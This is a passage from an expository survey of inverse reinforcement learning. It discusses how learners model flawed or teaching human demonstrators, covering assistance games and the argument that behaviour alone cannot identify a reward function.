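Another option is to compare several people who share a goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) assumes that demonstrator i acts on the reward function r + ε_i, where r is the true reward function and ε_i is that person's deviation from it. This comparison can reveal errors that differ between people but not errors they share, because adding some amount to r and subtracting it from every ε_i leaves everyone's behaviour unchanged. The tourists who all trusted the same misprinted map would mislead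 this learner unless it had other grounds for deciding which part was error.

### One policy for each goal

If a person has only a few possible goals, the learner may not need a planner. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who can reach the grocery shop by walking east and then north, or north and then east. Both routes take the same time, but they nearly always go north first because that route passes through a park. When they set off east one morning, a learner that assumes optimal behaviour can't tell whether they are going to the shop or to work, but a learner that has seen their earlier walks would infer that they are going to work.

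GRAIL collects demonstrations for each possible goal and trains a separate policy to imitate each set. Given part of a new journey, it measures how far each policy's actions are from the observed ones and picks the goal whose policy matches best. This method doesn't require knowing whether someone walks through the park by mistake or for pleasure, because the habit helps to identify the destination either way. Recognition is also fast because it involves no planning.

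Elhadad and colleagues measured GRAIL's accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed goals and false alarms. In a small grid where the demonstrator had a preferred route, GRAIL scored close to 1, while a method that learned optimal behaviour for each goal scored between 0.3 and 0.5. When the demonstrator made needless turns, GRAIL scored about 0.1 to 0.3 higher than the other method. On a simulated robot arm, it scored up to 0.4 higher with noisy movements, but no higher with clean, optimal ones.

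The researchers constructed all of this behaviour themselves and gave it consistent patterns, and imitation works best on behaviour of that kind. GRAIL also recognises only goals for which it has demonstrations. It has no policy for a third destination until it is trained on demonstrations of the person going there, whereas Shah and colleagues' network can, in principle, predict how the person would pursue a reward function they have never acted on.

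### Ranking flawed demonstrations

People can often recognise a good attempt they couldn't have made themselves. Someone who keeps taking a wrong turn on the way to a coffee shop still knows afterwards which trips got them there. If people rank their own attempts, the learner can rely on a model of how they judge behaviour, which may be more accurate than a model of how they produce it.

T-REX, a 2019 method, cuts ranked demonstrations into pieces and fits a reward function that gives higher totals to pieces from better demonstrations. Because it learns what separates good attempts from bad ones, it can sometimes find behaviour better than the best demonstration. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, point out that T-REX discards some information, since the demonstrations may also be better than behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

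Their own method, LEOPARD, combines successful demonstrations, failed ones, rankings of both, and choices between pairs of behaviours. It turns all of these into rankings and applies the exponential rule to each item τ_i:

P(τ_i ranks above the items below it) = exp(β R(τ_i)) / (exp(β R(τ_i)) + Σ exp(β R(τ_k)))

The sum runs over every item τ_k ranked below τ_i. The learner searches for the reward function that maximizes the product of these probabilities. If the product is above one half, each probability is too, so the reward function is consistent with every ranking.

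LEOPARD also uses the learner's own attempts. It ranks them below the successful demonstrations and above the failed ones, trains a policy on the resulting reward function, and repeats the process with the new attempts. With limited feedback, LEOPARD did considerably better than the usual approach of learning from demonstrations first and from choices afterwards.

However, Brown and colleagues generated the feedback by computer from the true reward function. The rankings were correct and the choices had only random errors, so the tests don't show what happens when people err consistently in one direction. LEOPARD also ranks successful demonstrations above everything the learner does, including later in training. If the learner outperforms a mediocre demonstrator, those rankings will be false. T-REX avoids this problem because it compares the demonstrations only with each other.

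### Language models as demonstrator models

Language models learn from a vast amount of writing about people, including descriptions of procrastination, forgetting and the planning fallacy. A language model might therefore serve as a demonstrator model without anyone having to list errors or collect thousands of demonstrations.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps Bayes' rule but gets the likelihood from a language model, which estimates how probable an action is for someone with a given goal and belief. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) takes a similar approach with a robot that helps a person build a structure, which the robot and the person see from different sides. A language model predicts plausible actions for each design the person might have in mind. The robot then favours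 the designs whose predicted actions match what the person did, without computing an optimal policy for each design.

This approach works only as well as the language model predicts flawed behaviour. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's predictions with people's answers to 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each one. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule of always taking the higher expected value. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. GPT-4o came closer to the human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

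Liu and colleagues also tested inference in the other direction, from choices to preferences. The models compared 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with that of a rational-choice model. People also tend to interpret others as more rational than they are, so a language model can seem to understand people well because it makes the same mistake.

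Those models date from 2024, and evidence about newer ones is less direct because most studies measure the models' own choices. These may be related to the models' predictions of people's choices, since GPT-4o answered similarly when Liu and colleagues asked it to choose as a person would. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 99 per cent of the gambles with a higher expected value than the safe option and 3 per cent of those with a lower one. The older GPT-4o-mini took 83 and 54 per cent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains by default.

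*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also reports near-rational choices from leading reasoning models. It found that people's choices were predicted fairly well by a version of prospect theory, a psychological model in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, with only four adjustable numbers. So for simple gambles, a short formula fitted to people is probably a safer model of a demonstrator than a reasoning model's own judgement.

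Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced language models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Human-like choices can have different causes, however. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium products, such as two jars of jam. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the researchers presented the purchase as a treat. According to the theory they tested, people do this because a treat makes them weigh quality more and price less. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably helped. A learner that relied on such a model could correctly predict which way a person's choice would shift but misjudge how much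 the person would pay for better jam.

Language models do better with false beliefs. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on scheduling problems in which some people had out-of-date information about others' calendars. In matched cases, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out every person's beliefs correctly, but found the best schedule given those beliefs only 68 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was nearly perfect at both. A demonstrator model needs both abilities, because it has to predict what a person will do as well as what they think. However, the correct answers were defined as what each person would do if they planned perfectly with the information they have, so a high score doesn't show that a model can predict bad planning.

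Training on human choices can make a language model's predictions more accurate. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier model, fine-tuned on the same collection of gambles, predicted choices about as well as other machine-learning models fitted to those data. But predicting a choice doesn't establish why the person made it, as Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*.

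*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses the language model more narrowly. A model that handles images and text proposes goals as short programs, and an explicit planner with limited computing power scores each one by how well it accounts for the demonstration. The language model's knowledge of people helps suggest what someone might want, but the researchers still specify by hand how a person with that goal would act.

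## The case for reading demonstrations as communication

The demonstrator models described so far explain a person's actions by their goals, beliefs, habits and errors. They leave out demonstrations meant to teach, such as a parent tying a shoelace slowly so that a child can follow. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes showing someone how to do a task from simply doing it.

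On this view, a learner should interpret a demonstration as a listener interprets a remark, by asking why the person chose it over the alternatives. A *literal learner* assumes that the person is only trying to achieve the goal, while a *pragmatic learner* assumes that the person also chose the behaviour to inform an observer.

### From doing to showing

Ho and colleagues build their model in three steps. The first is ordinary noisy rationality. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate moves gives P_doing(j | R), the probability that someone with reward function R takes path j when just doing the task. The second step adds an observer, a literal learner who sees the path and applies Bayes' rule to get P_observing(R | j), the probability of each reward function. The third step is a demonstrator who anticipates the observer's conclusion and favours paths that lead to the right one:

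P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

The number α sets how hard the demonstrator tries to be clear. At α = 0 they pick a path at random, and as α grows they get closer to always picking the clearest one. The same reasoning applies to teaching with examples. Someone explaining even numbers could offer 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. A random draw would be equally likely to produce either set, but a beginner who saw the first might conclude that only 2 is even.

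A grid with two rows of three squares shows how the formula applies to a path. The person starts in the middle of the bottom row, with the café at the top left and the park at the top right. The person can reach the café in two moves, either left then up or up then left. In this example, each unhelpful move has a probability of 0.1 and the helpful moves share the remaining probability.

| Path | Probability if doing, wants café | Probability if doing, wants park | Observer's probability of café | Probability if showing café, α = 10 |
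|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up | 0.405 | 0.010 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Up, left | 0.360 | 0.045 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Up, right | 0.045 | 0.360 | 0.11 | almost 0 |
| Right, up | 0.010 | 0.405 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

*A worked example of the three steps, with an even prior over the two goals.*

A person who is just going to the café takes the first two paths about equally often. But someone who wanted the park would have to make two bad moves to go left and then up, and only one to go up and then left. The left-then-up path is therefore the clearer signal that the goal is the café, and a person who is showing the goal takes it much more often. Ho and colleagues prove that this preference holds on a grid of this kind for any noisily rational model of doing, even though both paths reveal the goal by ending at the café.

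The model also predicts detours and loops. The observer counts a repeated move as new evidence each time, as with the person who kept turning right by mistake. A demonstrator can exploit this by making an informative move, returning by a route that reveals little, and making the same move again. The showing formula does not penalize wasted steps, but in practice Ho and colleagues limit path length and exclude paths that someone doing the task would be extremely unlikely to take. A model that assumes the demonstrator is only pursuing the goal would treat a loop as a mistake or, worse, infer a reward for something along it.

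### What people do when asked to show

In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues analysed data from 59 people who moved through a grid with three possible goals. They told the participants where the reward was. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner, who didn't know the location, did after seeing their moves.

Two of the goals could be reached by two paths, one of which made the person's destination clearer. For example, a person could reach one of these goals by going right and then up, but moving right first would also have suited someone heading for the lower right corner. People in the showing group took the clearer path an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the other group. The instruction to show therefore had a substantial effect, although the showing group still took the less clear path on more than a third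 of these trials.

The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people who were showing took swerving paths more often than those who weren't, on an average of 0.83 trials against 0.26. Ho and colleagues suggest that the swerve may have signaled a direct approach. If so, people communicate in ways the model doesn't include.

The second experiment used a richer reward function. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per visit, so there were eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round with a prize. After practice, the 58 people in the analysis learned which colours were safe. Half of them then played for points. The others also played for points, but knew that another person would watch their moves and apply the lesson to a different grid, and that they would receive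 a bonus for that person's score.

People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those demonstrating it wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth across the boundaries between safe colours. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. The extra steps carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points. The demonstrators would probably have looped less if each step had carried a penalty.

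A noisily rational model could treat the extra steps as randomness. To allow for this, Ho and colleagues fitted its noise level separately for each reward function, but the showing model still fitted the showing group better. The noisily rational model was a better fit for the group that was just doing the task.

They also gave both groups' paths to a standard IRL algorithm that assumes noisy rationality. The algorithm inferred rewards closer to the true ones from the paths of people who were showing than from the other group's. This is direct evidence that pedagogic demonstrations carry more information about the reward function than ordinary ones, and that a literal learner can use some of it. The experiment did not test whether a pragmatic learner would extract more.

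People also interpret behaviour this way. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026), 60 people placed identical-looking keys on trays to help a stranger work out which key opened which door, and 50 others judged the results. In one room, a key lay on a tray equally far from two doors. A literal reading gives each door a probability of one half, but people favoured the second door, apparently because a helpful designer with a key to the first door would have used a tray closer to it.

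Unlike the showing formula, Ying and colleagues' model of the designer subtracts a penalty for the distance the other person has to walk, so it balances clarity against efficiency. Its predictions correlated at 0.954 with where people put the keys, compared with 0.316 for a model based only on distance. The advantage was much smaller for people's interpretations (0.949 against 0.906). Closeness explains most of what people infer from a key's position, and pragmatic reasoning matters mainly in ambiguous layouts. People had to infer how the keys worked, but everyone already knew what the stranger wanted, so the study supports the general account of signalling more than its use for inferring rewards.

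### Assistance games

A demonstrator usually wants the learner to understand them so that the learner can help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds this motive into the problem with an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and learns about it from what the person does. It always aims to maximise the person's reward, so a robot that learns someone wants coffee will make them coffee rather than want some itself.

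The person teaches and the robot learns because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them. Neither receives a separate reward for teaching or learning. An example with paperclips and staples shows how this incentive changes the person's behaviour. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

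Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A person acting literally makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that θ is below a half, so it acts as if θ were the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

The same calculation gives the range of θ in which a mixed demonstration is better. Making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446), and by symmetry the upper limit of the range is 51/92 (about 0.554). A literal demonstrator would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

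Even when the robot in the example interprets demonstrations literally, as ordinary IRL does, the person does better by departing from the behavior the robot assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well instead of ones that earn the most reward. A literal model of the demonstrator can therefore become wrong because people understand how the learner uses it.

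Another test used simulated navigation with 500 random reward functions and a robot that learned by maximum-entropy IRL. A literal demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to take a path whose features were closer to those the robot would expect under the true reward function. In one example, this path visited both of the good areas. The robot inferred a more accurate reward function from the instructive demonstrations and lost less reward when it acted alone. Instruction worked best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations. If it assumed they were perfect, too many reward functions led to the same path, and the person could not show the robot which one was correct.

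### When each side anticipates the other

In Ho and colleagues' model, the demonstrator teaches a literal observer. A pragmatic learner knows that the person is teaching, the person may know that it knows, and so on without end. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, cut this regress short by looking for a pair of strategies that fit each other. The person chooses by

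π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)),

where b is the robot's current belief about θ, and a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions. After seeing a_H, the robot updates its belief with that same rule as the likelihood:

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) b(θ)

The two rules depend on each other through Q. An action's value to the person includes what the robot will do next, which depends on the robot's updated belief b′, and b′ depends on how the robot expects the person to choose. In a *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium*, these values, beliefs and choices are all consistent with one another. The person is still noisily rational, but the value of each action now includes its effect on the robot's belief.

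Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated kitchen. The person wants soup, but the robot initially expects salad. At one point the person waits. A literal robot learns too little from this, and the meal fails. A pragmatic robot infers that the person wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach then, and it helps finish the soup. The person takes the same actions in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from how the robot interprets them.

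With four recipes, the researchers compared a literal robot and a person who ignored its beliefs with a pair in equilibrium:

| Person's rationality | Literal pair | Pair in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24 | 29 |
| β = 2.5 | 38 | 70 |
| β = 5 | 46 | 97 |
| No errors | 71 | 100 |

*Percentage of meals that matched the person's recipe, from Fisac and colleagues.*

At β = 2.5, the equilibrium pair did about as well as a literal pair whose human member never erred. At β = 1, the signals were so noisy that anticipating them hardly helped. Both partners differ between the equilibrium and literal pairs, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better signals and how much from better interpretation.

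Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an action that serves even more purely as a signal in a similar task. In their solution, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Doing nothing wastes time, but preparing any ingredient might suggest the wrong dish. The researchers call their pilot study with real people very preliminary, though it gave some signs that people do teach robots this way.

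There may also be more than one equilibrium. In Fisac and colleagues' example, a person can press a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours works, but so does swapping them, as long as the person and the robot follow the same convention. If the robot computed the swapped convention and the person assumed the matching one, the robot would fetch the wrong object every time. People usually settle on the convention that stands out, so a robot would need some way to identify it.

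### Why the solutions are hard to compute

The robot can't treat the person as part of the environment, as it could in an ordinary planning problem, because the person's behaviour depends on how the robot will respond. In general, problems with two cooperating players who have different information are extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistance game is easier, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. The game reduces to a problem for a single planner who tracks the robot's belief about θ and gives both players instructions.

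At each step, that planner still has to choose an action for the robot and a rule that assigns the person an action for each possible θ. There are |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| such choices, where |A_H| and |A_R| are the numbers of actions available to the person and the robot, and |Θ| is the number of possible reward parameters. With three actions each and six recipes, there are 2,187 choices.

Malik and colleagues avoid the search over rules. During planning, the algorithm has the robot's response to each of the person's actions, and the person knows θ, so the algorithm can compute the person's best action directly. That leaves only |A_R| choices. In their cooking task with two ingredients, the older method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and ran out of memory at four. The new method took 0.3 seconds for six. It also works for noisily rational people, whereas the original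 solution required perfectly rational ones.

The remaining problem is still hard. Planning with an uncertain belief is *PSPACE-complete*, so computer scientists don't expect any fast method to solve every case. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found a limit for approximate solutions too, in a game with many short rounds where the person's preference can change between rounds. Their efficient algorithms earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a large class of problems widely thought to be hard. Their guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm, so the result is more useful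 for understanding how hard the problem is than for assisting real people.

A more practical approach is to fix a model of the person first and then train an assistant to respond to it as well as possible, rather than look for an equilibrium. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this with an assistant that helps someone build a house in a version of the game Minecraft. The assistant can't see the plan for the house, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. The model of the person combines planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 building sessions. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next action, and the assistant uses these predictions to search for helpful moves.

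In a study with real participants, the assistant significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. This resembles pragmatic interpretation, but the model of the person doesn't calculate how each action will change the assistant's beliefs. The assistant can learn to interpret only signals that the model produces.

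### A case with an exact solution

In some tasks, a single round of anticipation is enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a building task to show how this works and how a literal learner can get stuck. A person and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more. The person wants either a squat shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

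Suppose the person wants the squat shape and puts a block at the side. Let b be the probability that the robot gave to the squat shape beforehand. A perfectly rational person who ignores the robot's beliefs always plays the side for the squat shape. For the tall shape, the side and the top are equally good, so they play each half of the time. By Bayes' rule, the literal robot's new probability for the squat shape is

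b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

A prior of 0.2 rises to 0.33 at most, and to less if the robot assumes a noisier person, because the move is then less informative. If b is below one third, the result stays below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person instead puts their own block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it at the side. Nothing the person does can produce the squat shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot *incorrigible*, meaning that the person can't correct it.

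The pragmatic robot imagines a person who anticipates how a literal robot would respond. This imagined literal robot is noisily rational, so it sometimes picks the less promising block. With b = 0.2 and a robot rationality of 1, it plays the side with probability 0.34 after the person plays the side, and plays the top with probability 0.12 after the person plays the top. The person's expected scores are then:

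| Person wants | Person plays side | Person plays top |
|---|---|---|
| Squat shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

*Expected joint score when the person anticipates a noisy literal robot, calculated from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's rewards.*

The tie for the tall shape is gone, because a person who wants that shape now prefers the top, which removes the robot's doubt and makes a mistake less likely. Only someone who wants the squat shape would choose the side. The pragmatic robot therefore becomes certain after one move, whatever its prior, and adds the second block at the side. Unlike in the example of the coloured buttons, the literal model also determines which convention to use. The side was already the only good move for the squat shape, so it comes to signal that shape.

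Certainty requires a perfectly rational person. With the same prior and robot rationality, the probability of the squat shape after a block at the side depends heavily on β:

| Person's β | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| No errors | 0.33 | 1 |

*Calculated from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's model.*

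So for a very noisy person, pragmatic reasoning makes almost no difference. The result also depends on the imagined literal robot making some mistakes. If it never made mistakes and b were below one third, it would complete the tall shape after either move. A person who wanted the tall shape would again have no reason to prefer the top, so the signal would disappear.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies under two conditions. First, once the person anticipates the robot, no action can be best for more than one goal, so the robot can identify the goal from the action. Second, signalling must not reduce the reward, so the pair can do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block task meets both conditions, but the paperclip example fails the second because a person with θ = 0.49 has to accept 0.02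 less reward to send the better signal. When both conditions hold, the computation is fast, growing only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of actions available to the person and the robot.

If the best actions for different goals do overlap, a robot may be able to steer the task towards a point where they don't. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that looks for states in which people with different goals would act differently. Pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, so the robot learns little about the person's goal by watching that step. It plans ahead and chooses actions that bring a more revealing state closer while still making progress on the meal. In cooking tasks with up to 30 meals, it identified the person's goal earlier and more accurately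 than the methods it was compared with. The person doesn't have to be teaching deliberately.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's own test was a calculation with no human participants, so it shows what follows if people reason about the robot as assumed, but not whether they do. In response to the concern that people may not be teaching, they argue that a pragmatic robot is at least more responsive to what people do.

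## The case that behaviour alone cannot reveal a reward function

Every learner described so far, including the pragmatic one, assumes something about how people turn goals into actions. Researchers usually defend such assumptions by showing that they predict behaviour well. But two assumptions can predict the same behaviour and imply different goals, as with the tourists who might have loved the park or trusted a misprinted map. Some researchers conclude that no amount of observed behaviour can justify any demonstrator model.

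### The easy goal inference problem

In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this point by imagining a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how they would answer any question and react to any experiment. The *easy goal inference problem* is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks the problem is wide open, and very hard even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

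The table predicts the person perfectly, so a learner that relies on it can imitate them perfectly, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the learner has to decide which parts of the table are mistakes. The café-goer, for example, turns right at the junction on 12 per cent of trips. If those turns are errors, a helpful robot should always turn left. If the person wants to go to the park about one day in eight, it should sometimes turn right. The table could be the same in both cases. Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair" in IRL because it determines where the learner should depart from the person's behaviour.

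Ordinary machine learning can't supply this model, because it improves models by comparing their predictions with data, and two models that divide the same behaviour differently into goals and mistakes make identical predictions. The more principled approach of asking what the human brain is optimising may not help either. Christiano suspects that the best answer would be something like reproductive success, which an assistant should not pursue on someone's behalf.

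### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Like Shah and colleagues, they assume that a planner p turns a reward function R into behaviour, written as the policy p(R). A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume that it knows π completely.

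Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

A small example shows how this affects Bayesian inference. Someone reaches the junction every morning and every evening, and can turn left to the café or right to the park. They turn left in the morning and right in the evening. Suppose the learner considers three reward functions: the person always wants the café, always wants the park, or wants the café in the morning and the park in the evening. With two states (morning and evening) and two actions (left and right), there are four possible policies. A planner assigns one policy to each reward function, so there are 4³, or 64, planners. Whichever reward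 function is true, exactly 16 of the 64 produce the observed turns. If the learner considers all planners equally likely, the behaviour therefore has a probability of one quarter under every reward function, and the learner's posterior is the same as its prior.

A learner can reduce ordinary reward ambiguity by watching the person in new environments. That doesn't help here, because every reward function still has a planner that fits whatever the person does in them.

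### Three degenerate explanations

Many of the planners in this count are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann construct three that are hard to exclude on general grounds, even though they are useless for finding out what someone wants.

The *indifferent planner* returns the observed policy regardless of the reward function, so it fits that policy even if every reward is zero. The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It fits if each action the person took has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and it fits if we reverse the signs of those rewards.

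| Planner | Morning, left | Morning, right | Evening, left | Evening, right | Best turns under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Left, then right |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Right, then left |

*Rewards in the junction example. The person turns left in the morning and right in the evening.*

All three explanations predict the person's turns perfectly. An assistant that believed the first would have no reason to do anything, one that believed the second would copy the person, and one that believed the third would do the opposite. A fourth explanation, that the person wants coffee both times but gets lost when tired, fits the turns equally well, and an assistant that believed it would turn left both times.

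### How much a wrong choice can cost

If every reward function remains possible, the learner could still look for a policy that is safe under all of them, but a result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) limits how far this can succeed. The result concerns agents whose observed reward signal may be wrong in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to IRL by treating flawed behaviour as a corrupted version of the best behaviour.

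Here regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function. The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse:

1. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the highest total reward any policy can collect, M, and the lowest, m. The most that any policy could lose is then M − m.
2. If the learner's policy collects V under R, its regret is M − V.
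3. Under −R the same policy collects −V, while the best policy collects −m. Its regret is V − m.
4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

If each reward in the junction example lies between −1 and 1 and there is no discounting, the day's total runs from −2 to 2, so a policy can lose at most 4 relative to the best policy. Any fixed choice of turns risks losing all 4. A learner that flips a coin each time loses at most 2 on average, and by the theorem no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

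This is a worst case, and it requires every reward function to remain possible. The proof gives no estimate of how likely such a loss is. A learner with a good prior over what people want could do much better on average, but the improvement would come from the prior rather than from the behaviour.

### Why simple explanations don't settle it

Several theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object.

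Given the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour, a short program can apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy, and another can turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. A similar argument applies to reversing the reward function. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does a pair with reward function −R and a planner that flips the sign back before applying p, and describing this pair takes only two extra minus signs.

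Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any programming language in which these basic operations are short. The more general claim, that simplicity can't identify the right explanation, is only semi-formal because complexity depends on the language. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the correct planner and reward function. Such a language seems unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

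The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so an explanation that is 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. If the correct pair were the simplest of all, this prior might favour it strongly over the degenerate ones, even if they were only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely because they conjecture, based on informal arguments, that the correct pair is much more complex than the simplest one. The correct planner has to specify how large each error is, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and people sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument for the other answer. Nobody has found a simple rule for separating goals from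 errors, despite centuries of trying.

These arguments make it plausible that the correct pair is complicated, but they don't show that it is more complicated than necessary. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the correct pair might be the shortest way to generate it. The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument, but the result about reversal doesn't depend on it. Even if the correct pair were the simplest, the choice between it and its mirror image could depend on whether the language has a shorter word for "highest" or for "lowest".

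Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting only that of the planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the two to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in the morning and greedy in the evening. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing Armstrong's forum post on the argument, writes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to the different simplicity measures that machine-learning systems use, though he expects them to be insufficient too.

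### Normative assumptions

A learner can avoid these results by making an assumption that observations alone cannot supply, about which reward functions are likely or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

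Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, gives some examples of such assumptions: people are at least weakly rational, they often fail to think of options they have never seen, and it is a bias when, in a particular case, an irrelevant number influences a price. Every method in the earlier sections relies on assumptions like these. Some assume noisy rationality, and Shah and colleagues' learned planner needed to assume either that people are nearly optimal or that their goals in some tasks are known.

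Armstrong holds that we can still learn something about what people want. The practical question is how many normative assumptions a learner needs and whether people can supply them correctly.

### How far common sense goes

The most obvious assumption is that people are close to optimal. This rules out the anti-greedy explanation but not the greedy one, because someone who values exactly what they did has behaved optimally. The learner also needs to restrict the reward function, for example by assuming that people value places rather than particular turns at particular times.

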